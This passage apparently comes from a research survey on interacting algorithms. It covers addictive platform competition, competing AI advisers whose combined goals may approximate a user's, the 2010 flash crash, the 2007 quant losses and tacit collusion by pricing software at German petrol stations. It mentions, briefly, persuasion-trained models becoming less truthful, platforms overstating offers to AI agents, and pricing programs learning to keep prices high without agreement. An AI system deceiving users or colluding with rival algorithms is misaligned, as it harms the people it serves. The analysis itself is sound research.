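2(1 − e^−(1−d)) = 1 − e^−(2−d).

The solution is d ≈ 0.51, and the user gets about 0.77. This is less than the 0.86 she got from the monopolist, even though she now has two services. Each platform gets one hour, the same as if both had stayed at zero, but the user gets 0.49 less than she would have in that case.

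An additional rival can make the user better off. Solving the same condition for three platforms gives d ≈ 0.22 and a payoff of about 1.09, which is better than under monopoly, because the user values variety and can drop a platform more easily when two others remain. To remove the effect of variety, Ichihashi and Kim also compare rival platforms with the same number of jointly managed ones. Three jointly managed platforms would choose d = 0 and give the user a payoff of 1.46. By this comparison, rivalry harms the user for any number of platforms if her time is short enough.

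The monopoly result also relies on the generous assumption that an indifferent monopolist does what is best for the user. In the example, the monopolist neither gains nor loses by raising d. It could go as high as d = 2, where the user gets no benefit, and still receive both hours. Ichihashi and Kim drop this assumption in a version where addictive features cost money to develop. If the cost is high enough, rivals choose more addictive designs than joint managers would, however much time the user has. The platforms would then earn more if they all agreed to a cap on addictiveness.

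The harm depends on platforms sharing users. Ichihashi and Kim note that if a user could join only one platform, competition would drive addictiveness down to zero. Overlap also separated the unstable models in the previous section from the stable ones, where learners that divided the population mostly settled.

### When the user has time to spare

Now suppose that each hour online costs the user 0.5, because she gives up work, sleep or something else she values. On a platform with d = 0 she would stop after 0.69 hours. If she has more time than that, a monopolist gains by becoming more addictive, because this lengthens her total use. It can continue until she is about to leave. Ichihashi and Kim plot this case, and solving it for three limits on her time gives the following figures:

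| Hours available | One platform: d | One platform: user's payoff | Two platforms: d | Two platforms: user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 or more | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

When a user has only 0.6 hours, attention is scarce and a second platform hurts her. With one hour, a monopolist would take everything the service is worth to her, and a rival prevents that. Once she has two hours, competition makes no difference. Each hour of use is an equal burden, so joining one platform doesn't make another less attractive, and each behaves like a monopolist. If the burden per hour rose with use, the platforms would still compete for her.

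Competition is therefore more likely to harm users when an app's extra minutes come from other apps, and more likely to protect them when those minutes come from sleep or work. Field experiments discussed later provide some evidence that platforms are substitutes.

### Usage limits and paid services

A regulator that can't control addictive design might limit the time people spend on platforms. In the table, limiting the user of a single platform to 0.69 hours would bring d to zero and give her a payoff of about 0.15, the highest she can get there. With two platforms, cutting her limit from two hours to 0.6 raises her payoff from 0 to 0.11, but d stays above zero. Ichihashi and Kim prove that no limit on total time removes addictiveness when there is more than one platform, because the platforms still compete over how she divides that time.

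A limit on total time can also backfire if attention is already scarce. In the earlier example, where spending time did not itself reduce the user's payoff, cutting her two hours to one would lower d from 0.51 to 0.17, but her payoff would fall from 0.77 to 0.56. A separate limit of one hour per platform works much better. Neither platform can take time from the other, so both set d = 0 and she gets the full 1.26.

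People can't get these gains by setting their own limits. If one user among millions restricts her time, no platform changes its design, so she puts up with the restriction and gets none of the benefit. Each user therefore chooses the loosest limit, although all of them might be better off with a stricter one.

In the model, platforms that earn a fixed fee and sell no attention have no reason to be addictive, so they all choose d = 0. But they also charge as much as they can without losing the user. In the example with two free hours, each of two paid platforms charges about 0.40, which leaves her with 0.47, compared with 0.77 from the addictive, free ones. Addictive rivals have to offer her more because an hour saved by leaving one of them is worth more on the other. Ichihashi and Kim prove this advantage of free services only for a user whose total time is fixed. Competition between paid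 services does help her, since a monopolist would charge the full 0.86 and leave her with nothing.

### Rivals that supply information

Economic theories of persuasion start with a sender, such as a company or an AI provider, that decides which facts to reveal, and a receiver who draws correct conclusions from them and acts. The sender can leave facts out but can't lie. Ruling out lies is a strong assumption for AI systems, because in later experiments models trained to persuade became less truthful.

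Competition can reduce information even when senders are honest. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of all patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if its chance of working well is above 50 percent. Each company decides whether to reveal which patients its drug helps.

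If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25 percent of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34 percent, because some of the cautious patients now buy. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20 percent, while its silent rival sells to 40 percent. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so neither reveals anything. A single owner of both companies would reveal everything.

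If each company can also test the other's drug, each has a reason to reveal which patients its rival's drug doesn't help, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this into a condition they call *Blackwell-connected*: whatever the others reveal, each sender can produce any more informative result that the group could, by changing only what it reveals itself. Under this condition, competition never leaves the receiver with less information than collusion would, but without it, competition does so for some sets of sender preferences. An assistant that can check its rivals' claims comes closer to meeting the condition than an advertiser that can describe only its own product.

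Other work broadly supports the hopeful view. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models several similar senders and finds that each reveals more about its own offer as their number grows, approaching full disclosure. A laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), found that two senders together revealed more than one did and that receivers earned more, but the senders stopped short of the full disclosure that theory predicted.

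### When selfish goals add up to the user's

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this theory to AI assistants. They ask whether a user can get good advice when no provider shares her goals. Let u(a, y) be the value to her of taking action a when the world is in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. Their condition is that some weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, satisfy

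|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The constant c only shifts the scale, and ε measures how far the best combination of the providers' goals is from the user's goal. The user doesn't need to know the weights, because it is enough that they exist.

The main example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every AI prefers treatments that work but also favors its sponsor's drugs. Since each drug has only one maker, one sponsor's gain is another's loss. Averaging the AIs' goals therefore cancels the favoritism and leaves the patient's benefit. The condition holds exactly if all the relevant companies take part, even though no single AI is trustworthy.

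A courtroom example in the same paper shows how rivalry uses this. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is, and 0 for any acquittal. The defense lawyer scores 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is, and 0 for any conviction. The two lawyers' scores always add up to the judge's.

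Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defense lawyer presents every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A defendant presented as innocent is then equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge acquits when in doubt. The judge scores 1.67 on average, compared with 2 under full information.

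This can't last once the lawyers take each other into account, because the prosecutor could raise his own average from 0.67 to 1.33 by revealing everything. The same is true whenever the lawyers' scores add up to the judge's, since anything that helps the judge must then help at least one lawyer, who will do it. The combined scores of AI providers match the user's only approximately. If faithful advice would improve the user's result by more than 2ε, at least one provider would gain by offering it, so there is no equilibrium in which none of them does.

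Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this guarantee, which differ mainly in how the user behaves:

- She questions all the AIs and draws perfect conclusions from their answers. If one fully aligned AI could teach her the best action, she does at least as well in every equilibrium as she would with that AI, minus 2ε.
- She reports her beliefs honestly during each conversation and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. She still gets close to the best possible result if what she knows and what the AIs know largely overlap, though her mistakes and the limited length of the conversations add to the shortfall.
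- She tests every AI in advance, then uses only the one that serves her best. She again does as well as with an aligned AI, minus 2ε, and this version needs no assumption about who knows what.

In all three, providers fix how their models will behave before the user chooses what to do. This assumption is reasonable for a model whose weights stay the same after release, but less so for an assistant that keeps adapting to its user and its rivals. The paper also acknowledges that it is demanding to assume that providers reach equilibrium in a very complex game and that the user correctly interprets what she hears.

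### Testing the condition

The experiments in the paper mostly test whether suitable weights exist. In the first, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, instructing it to answer like an ordinary person. They used these ratings to represent the user's goal, then created 100 AI "providers" by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination of providers had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single provider.

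The film experiment used people's average ratings in the MovieLens dataset as the goal and 100 differently instructed models as providers. The best combination cut the error by about 75 percent. Simply averaging the models did worse than the best single one, so the choice of weights mattered. A second experiment compared nine language models with individual respondents in OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers. Combinations again matched people's opinions better than any single model.

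The ETHICS test is a favorable case because the user and the providers were the same model with slightly different instructions. Much of their disagreement may have been noise, which cancels out easily. The result held with more varied instructions, such as judging like a utilitarian or a legal analyst, but none of these models had an owner who gained from the user's choices. A separate simulation of markets with up to six providers gave the providers their own goals and computed the equilibria. The user never did worse than the theory guarantees, and adding a second provider usually helped her considerably.

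Real providers serve many people with different goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar guarantee can hold for every user at once if each provider can tailor its model to each person. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, there are equilibria in which no user learns anything useful. A provider may withhold a fact because it dislikes what some users would do with it, which also keeps the fact from everyone else. Personalization can thus protect people when rivals are suitably opposed, although it made a monopoly more powerful in the simple model by Hardt and colleagues described earlier.

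### Opposed and shared biases

The two lines of theory differ on which biases can cancel. The argument below is an inference from comparing their formulas, and neither Ichihashi and Kim nor Collina and colleagues make it.

Biases that point in different directions can cancel, as the favoritism toward drug sponsors does, but a bias that all the rivals share remains. Suppose every medical AI favors its sponsor and also prefers prescribing some drug to recommending exercise. Averaging their advice removes the favoritism toward particular companies but leaves the preference for drugs.

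The same holds for time. Let provider i's goal be Uᵢ = u + bᵢt, where t is the user's total time online and each bᵢ is positive. Any weighted average of these goals is u plus t times an average of the bᵢ, and that average can't be smaller than the smallest bᵢ. Canceling the bias would require a negative weight or a provider that wants the user to spend less time online. If the least biased provider values an extra hour at 0.1 and the user's time could vary by three hours, 2ε is at least 0.3 on a scale where the user's best possible outcome is 1, so the guarantee would be very weak.

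Each platform also wants the user's time for itself. That part of the conflict does cancel when the platforms' scores are added, because an hour on one app is an hour not spent on another. But a pure engagement score contains no term for the user's benefit, so the sum is only total watch time. If that total is fixed, the sum is a constant that doesn't measure what is good for her. Ichihashi and Kim's platforms therefore fail the condition even when attention is completely scarce.

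When the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but that doesn't necessarily mean users are harmed. The harm in Ichihashi and Kim's model also depends on what rivals can do to the user. An honest adviser can supply a fact that a rival left out, but a restrained platform can't undo a rival's addictive design. In the worked example, if one platform alone cut d from 0.51 to zero, it would keep only 0.74 of its hour, and the user would spend the rest on its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages, which fits poorly with people who have little time and full lock screens.

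*A model of expertise* (2001), an older paper, reaches a similar conclusion about a decision maker who can consult two experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction.

The distinction also helps clarify a dispute about social media. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue on the website ProMarket that weak competition lets platforms design feeds around engagement. They reason that if users had more good alternatives, platforms would have to give them what they want. But they concede that advertising-funded rivals have the same incentives. TikTok's arrival prompted YouTube and Instagram to build similar products, and all three still maximized predicted engagement. On this evidence, another advertising-funded feed would help users less than a service that earns its money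 differently.

A toy simulation modestly supports that view. In Carvalho's *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), 1,000 simulated users could cooperate with or exploit one another, and they copied the recommender choices of more successful neighbors. A recommender that suggested cooperative contacts competed with one standing in for an engagement maximizer, and its share of users grew from 10 percent to more than half. The share of cooperative users reached about 47 percent, compared with 6 percent under the engagement maximizer alone. But one competitor was well aligned from the start, and each user had only one recommender at a time, so the simulation didn't test what happens when recommenders share a bias or when several steer the same user.

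Exaggeration is another bias that rivals can share. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a personal AI agent that compares offers from several platforms, each of which can overstate how well its offer suits the user. If the agent believes the descriptions, there is an equilibrium in which every platform makes the highest possible claim. The descriptions then carry no information, so the agent does no better than choosing at random. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), where platforms pick the AI models that will win them the most users, adding platforms or models doesn't necessarily make users better off either.

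Zheng and colleagues study a remedy in which the agent compares what the user got from each choice with what the platform promised, then discounts that platform's later claims accordingly. The agent learns only about the platform it chose, so the number of choices needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

More choice can therefore hurt at first. Suppose a user's original platform offers a value of 0.5 and her agent gains access to nineteen more. One of the new platforms offers 1 and the rest offer nothing, but all twenty claim to offer 1. Over the first ten choices, she averages at most 0.15. In a simulated market, users with such an agent did better by the end than they would have on their original platform. In a market built from Amazon data, checking corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed where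 they were.

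## Trading records of crashes among interacting algorithms

Electronic exchanges log every trade, and regulators can find out which account made it. Researchers can use these logs to check whether real trading programs fall into the spirals that the mathematical models allow and in what order the steps occur. The best-studied case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). No news that afternoon could explain both the fall and the recovery.

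### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades electronically in Chicago. One contract is worth $50 times the level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That was roughly $55,000 on the day of the crash. Investors who own shares can insure against a fall by selling E-minis, because they profit on the contracts if the index drops.

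At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which the press later named as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, at any price and with no time limit. A joint staff report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats this sale as the trigger. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines the same events using a record of every E-mini transaction and the accounts on both sides. The two studies aren't independent, since the regulators drew on an early version of the paper.

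| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The E-mini begins a steep fall of nearly 5 percent |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:49 | Shares in Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
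| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 2:55 to 3:08 | The E-mini returns to about its earlier level |

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The 16 high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of all volume on the preceding three days, though they rarely held much for long. These firms bought some of what the program sold, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Slower firms of the same type, which the paper calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could therefore absorb less than a tenth of the planned sale.

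A fast trader that has reached its limit can only pass contracts on, often to another fast trader, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Their joint report found that in the fourteen seconds ending at 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start.

Other traders bought cheap E-minis in Chicago and sold the same companies' shares in New York, individually or through SPY, a fund that holds the whole index. This kind of trade, called *arbitrage*, normally keeps prices in the two markets together, but that afternoon it also spread the selling from Chicago to New York. Falling share prices set off stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and many of these orders found hardly any buyers. Some were filled at placeholder quotes,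 which dealers had posted far from the market price because the rules required them to quote something. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, including one in Apple at almost $100,000 a share.

### Volume as a signal

Traders often sell a fixed share of volume to avoid disturbing the price, because heavy trading usually means many buyers. On May 6, much of the volume came from programs reselling what they had just bought. The selling program sold faster as this volume rose, although the number of investors who wanted to keep the contracts had not risen with it.

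The program sold about five times as fast as it would have at the previous days' trading volume. Over the three days before, roughly 5,900 contracts changed hands each minute. At that rate, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order. It actually sold about 35,000 in the first thirteen minutes, or 2,700 a minute. According to CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, the market traded about 1.6 million contracts in the hour from 2:00, four and a half times the average of the previous days.

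Simple arithmetic shows how the loop can build. Suppose other investors would trade V₀ contracts a minute without the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. Volume in the next minute is then

V′ = V₀ + 0.09mV.

Volume settles at 1.1 times V₀ if nobody resells (m = 1), at 1.8 times V₀ if m is 5, and at 10 times V₀ if m is 10. If m is above about 11, volume keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or the market runs out of buyers. The true value of m is unknown and surely changed from minute to minute. Some of the extra volume came from outside the loop, because the day had been turbulent well before 2:32.

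The fast traders' behavior hardly changed during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues estimated how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three earlier days. They then tested whether this relationship changed while prices were crashing and found no significant change overall. The same test did find a change among the slower market makers. A regulator who had examined the sixteen fast accounts on an earlier, quiet day would have seen much the same trading pattern as during the crash.

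On the days before May 6, high-frequency traders made about 55 percent of the aggressive sales just before the best buying price dropped, compared with 34 percent of aggressive sales overall. They did much the same on May 6, and shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. Selling slightly ahead of a fall is profitable on an ordinary day, but it can speed up the fall when few buyers remain. The data can't establish how much it did so on May 6, because traders' holdings and prices affect each other within the same second.

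### Disputed causes

Several market participants told Euromoney, in *Securities trading*, that they did not believe the mutual fund's sale had caused the crash. The sale does look small next to the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, however, measures orders against how fast a particular market normally absorbs trades, rather than against clock time. By that measure, the 2010 order imbalance was an outlier and large enough to cause a crash.

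The program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering. This timing is harder to explain if one reckless seller caused the crash alone. If the program's selling had been enough to drive prices down, they should have kept falling. Something else must have changed around 2:45, and the researchers disagree about what it was.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down before the crash. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Without arbitrage, the mutual fund could sell only to buyers in Chicago, even while the same basket of shares was worth over 1 percent more in New York. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate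 that this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the order's value. On this account, the fund was a victim of the crash, though it may still have helped to start it.

The pause is the usual explanation for the recovery. For five seconds, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not trade, which gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, at almost the same moment, SPY trades began to be labeled as late on the public price feed. Reports of these trades had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash, and the rules required the label once the delay reached 90 seconds. The recovery began immediately after the labeling started. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices they saw, and returned once the stale ones were labeled. But it is equally possible that frantic trading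 caused the delay and that the pause was needed to clear it. Aldrich and colleagues leave the question open.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from Hounslow in west London, with manipulating the E-mini by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. Regulators had not previously alleged that manipulation played a role in it, Fortune (2015) reported. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* states that he also admitted the allegations in the civil complaint as part of a proposed settlement.

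The admission is weak evidence of what caused the crash, since Sarao knew what orders he had placed but not how thousands of other accounts reacted to them. Aldrich and colleagues tested whether his orders caused it, using a record of every change to the list of waiting orders, timed to the millisecond. Sarao's orders were far from the current price, and the researchers found almost no relationship between imbalances in buy and sell orders at that distance and later price movements. They conclude that he is highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They also acknowledge that some programs may have searched for signals among such distant orders, which nobody can rule out afterward.

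The best-supported explanation of the fall is still the joint report's, that a large and badly paced sale hit a thin market. Aldrich and colleagues found this consistent with the more detailed data, and their simulation produced crashes under the same conditions. The simulated risk of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders taking up waiting orders to slower investors trading on what they thought shares were worth. The explanation of the recovery is much less secure.

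### Funds that held the same shares

In the flash crash, the programs affected one another through trades they could all see. Three years earlier, a group of hedge funds had come to depend on one another without knowing how closely. The funds used computer models to pick shares expected to do well, which they bought, and shares expected to do badly, which they *shorted* (borrowed and sold, hoping to buy them back for less). The two sides were about equal, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have made little difference to the funds.

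On August 7 and 8, 2007, many of these funds lost heavily while the wider market barely moved. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reports losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month at some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry. Goldman Sachs's finance chief described price movements of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row, which would have been practically impossible if the bank's models had been right. The losses continued on August 9. Prices reversed on August 10, undoing much of the damage, but many funds missed part of the rebound because they had already reduced their positions.

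Khandani and Lo's explanation begins with one or more large funds closing out positions quickly, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgages or other credit. To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. This moves prices against every other fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then have to close their positions too.

Borrowing makes the chain reaction stronger. A fund with $100 million of its investors' money might own $400 million of shares and short another $400 million, so its positions total eight times its capital. If prices on both sides move 1 percent against it, the fund loses $8 million, leaving $92 million. Its positions still total $800 million, so to get back to eight times capital it must close $64 million of them. Those trades push prices in the direction that hurts other funds with the same positions.

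Unlike in Piliouras and Yu's model of hedge funds, the feedback here was self-fulfilling, because each sale confirmed the losses that led to the next one. Selling more slowly would have spread out the damage, but a fund can't wait when its lenders demand cash.

In a second paper under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used about 805 million trades in the shares of 1,500 companies to date the events more precisely. Their simulations point to a small unwind on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on August 6, from the market's opening until 1:00 p.m. On August 8, firms that normally profit by buying what others urgently need to sell seem to have withdrawn some of their money. This made the remaining sales more damaging, as the shortage of buyers did in 2010.

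Nobody could see the overlap by looking at one fund. Hedge funds keep their positions secret from rivals, and a share's price doesn't reveal who owns it or how much they have borrowed. Each fund looked well diversified because it held several hundred positions, and its risk model used past prices to estimate how likely they were to lose money together. But past prices gave little sign of the risk, because shares with the same owners fall together mainly when those owners sell together, and they had not done so on this scale before. Rothman, an analyst at an investment bank, wrote afterward that the models understated the danger because they weren't calibrated for a market in which quantitative funds had become an asset class of their own.

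One visible symptom was a decline in profits. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's worst-performing shares and shorting the best, and found that its expected profits had fallen over the years. Funds therefore needed to borrow more to earn the returns their investors expected. A fund manager could have concluded that competition had increased, but could not have known which rivals held the same shares or how close they were to having to sell.

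In 2007 the two researchers wrote that some professionals certainly knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even people directly involved may not have been fully aware of their wider surroundings. They had no access to any fund's positions, and they stress that their evidence is indirect. A simulated strategy that loses money in the same week as real funds makes the explanation plausible, but it can't identify the fund that sold first or prove that there was one.

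The role of algorithms is also easy to overstate, because Khandani and Lo doubt that any particular trading model broke down, and people may have made many of the decisions to sell. The models did lead funds to buy similar shares, since the funds analyzed the same data with similar methods. This similarity is most relevant to steering, where several apps may all depend on the same users' tolerance for notifications.

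### Price spikes shorter than a second

Crashes much smaller than the two famous ones give a better idea of how common such events are. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, counted 18,520 crashes and upward spikes in American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half. They included only events in which the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and by more than 0.8 percent in total.

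Such events were much more common at durations too short for a person to react. Johnson and colleagues suggest that programs have few strategies to choose from at these speeds, so crowds of them end up making the same trade at once. This would be a fast version of the overlap among the quantitative funds. But price data alone don't show how many programs took part in each event.

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon traced most of the small crashes they studied to intermarket sweep orders. These orders let a trader sell immediately at one exchange, at successively worse prices, without that exchange checking whether another has a better price. A single large sweep can push a price down ten times in a row within a fraction of a second. That would count as a crash even if no other program reacted, so it would be evidence about exchange rules more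 than about interacting algorithms.

The threshold also makes low-priced shares more likely to qualify. American shares usually move in steps of at least one cent, so ten steps amount to more than 0.8 percent for any share priced below $12.50, while a $100 share has to move by more than 80 cents. Other researchers, using different definitions, have found far fewer events. *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs* cites a study that identified 65 flash crashes in 37 leading French shares during 2013, or fewer than two per share. The figure of 18,520 is best read as a count of very fast price movements, an unknown fraction of which came from programs reacting to one another.

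### August 2024

On August 5, 2024, Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell 12.4 percent. Before the New York market opened, the VIX, which measures how much investors expect American shares to fluctuate, reached 65.7, up from 23.4 at the previous close. It ended the day at 38.6. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, published two analyses of these events.

*The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* attributes much of the turbulence's severity to investors who had borrowed cheaply, often in yen, to buy other assets. As prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral and the investors had to sell, much as quantitative funds did in 2007. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* concludes that the VIX's jump before the market opened came mainly from dealers' quotes, not trades. The VIX formula uses the midpoint between the prices at which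 dealers offer to buy and sell certain options. Dealers widen the gap between these prices when they face uncertainty. For a very cheap option, the buying price can't fall below zero, so a wider gap raises the midpoint even if nobody trades.

Both explanations rest on borrowing and thin markets, and neither requires AI. But like the volume figures of 2010, the VIX reading could have misled a trading program. A program designed to sell shares whenever the VIX rises would have treated the jump as a change in investors' expectations, when much of it reflected cautious quoting by dealers.

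### Days without a crash

A reconstruction can establish the order of events and often a mechanism. But researchers choose days to reconstruct because something went wrong, and the same mechanism may have operated on many other days without doing harm. To estimate how dangerous the mechanism is, they also need records from those other days.

Aldrich and colleagues compared the flash crash of May 6, 2010, with August 9, 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any other day in its history. Investors were nervous on both days, and the E-mini's price followed a very similar path between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m., except that it did not suddenly plunge in 2011. Heavy automated traffic in an anxious market is therefore not enough to cause a crash.

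According to the joint report, an individual trader's sales of E-minis reached 75,000 contracts in a day only twice in the year before the flash crash, and one of those sellers was the same mutual fund company. That time, the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, and no crash followed. This suggests that pacing matters, but the market was also calmer that day, and three large sales are too few to separate the effect of pacing from that of market conditions.

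Nobody can test whether a slower program would have prevented the crash, because that would require rerunning the afternoon of May 6 with only that program changed. Researchers can do such reruns in a simulated market, but only with simulated traders in place of the real ones.

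## Field studies of coordination without agreement in pricing and ad bidding

Pricing software runs all the time, so economists can study it without waiting for a market crash or other failure. They compare petrol stations, online sellers or landlords that use the software with others that don't, often over several years. They mainly ask whether it leads to *implicit coordination*, in which rivals settle on mutually profitable behavior without agreeing or communicating. In pricing, economists call this tacit collusion. It produces a *supracompetitive price*, which is higher than independent one-shot competition would produce.

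### How matching price cuts keeps prices up

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so it earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and draws 300 litres an hour from the other, it earns 800 × €0.08, or €64 an hour. Once the other matches the cut, each sells 500 litres an hour again, at a margin of 8 cents, and earns €40. Compared with its original earnings, the station that cut its price first gains €14 an hour until its rival responds and loses €10 an hour afterwards.

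If prices return to their old level after a day, the cut is profitable only if the rival takes more than ten hours to respond. The station can earn up to €336 extra against an owner who checks prices once a day, but against a program that matches within five minutes, it earns about €1 extra and then loses €239. A program that has learned this from experience, or a manager who has worked it out, will not cut the price. The stations never have to contact each other, and an observer would see only two programs responding promptly to lower prices, which looks like vigorous competition.

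Matching preserves a high price, but one seller has to raise the price first and risk losing customers until the other follows. Fast software reduces that risk too, since a program can withdraw an increase within minutes if the other seller doesn't follow.

### German petrol stations

Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, so a pricing program can track every local rival. Pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first field study of how this software affects margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

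No public record lists the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary that shares the study's title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They used four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each marker, they found the week in which the station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

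Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, an owner who expects good years ahead may be more willing to invest. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision at the brand's headquarters. Headquarters may help pay for new technology at many stations, regardless of each station's prospects. The estimate relies only on the part of adoption that the brand's decision predicts.

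| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| All adopters, on average | Up about 15 percent |
| Station with no local rival | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Up 30 to almost 40 percent |

The range in the last row comes from two summaries of the same research. Clark and Ershov give almost 40 percent, while MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent. The 28 percent that Hammond and colleagues cite for markets with two stations comes from an early draft. These percentages are increases in the margin, not the full price. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 15 percent increase is 1.5 cents, which few drivers would notice.

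The comparison between kinds of market is the strongest part of the study. Stations without rivals did not gain from the software, and neither did a station that adopted it alone, though both should have if it raised margins only by forecasting demand better. Where all the local stations adopted, they also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Part of this result follows from the method, because the study uses a faster response to rivals as one of its four signs of adoption. The difference between cuts and increases does not follow from the method, and the matching mechanism would produce it.

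Margins did not rise at once. Econlife's *Algorithmic Gasoline Prices* (2020), which summarizes the early draft, reports that the researchers suspected the programs took about a year to learn. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that coordination took about a million price changes in the best-known simulations of pricing programs, which would take 114 years at the German stations' rate of about one change an hour. Commercial programs may learn faster, though, because they first train on past prices and sales, and newer learning methods may need less experience than the one in those simulations. The delay is consistent with gradual learning, but a year is also long enough for software firms to retune their products or for station managers to stop overriding them.

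The higher margins could have other causes. A brand that paid for software may have introduced a new pricing policy at the same time, and the software's estimated effect would then include the policy's. Margins did not rise at stations without rivals, which is evidence against this explanation unless the new policy was about rivals. Byrne and de Roos, in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), describe such a policy in another urban petrol market, where dominant firms spent three years leading price increases and running price experiments until the others followed and margins rose. A German firm that began similar experiments would have changed its prices more often, so it might have been mistaken for a software adopter.

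Pricing rules can also affect margins. According to DICE, a competition institute in Düsseldorf, German petrol margins rose by an average of about six cents a litre after new rules took effect in April 2026. That was long after the study period, but it shows how much factors other than the software can change margins.

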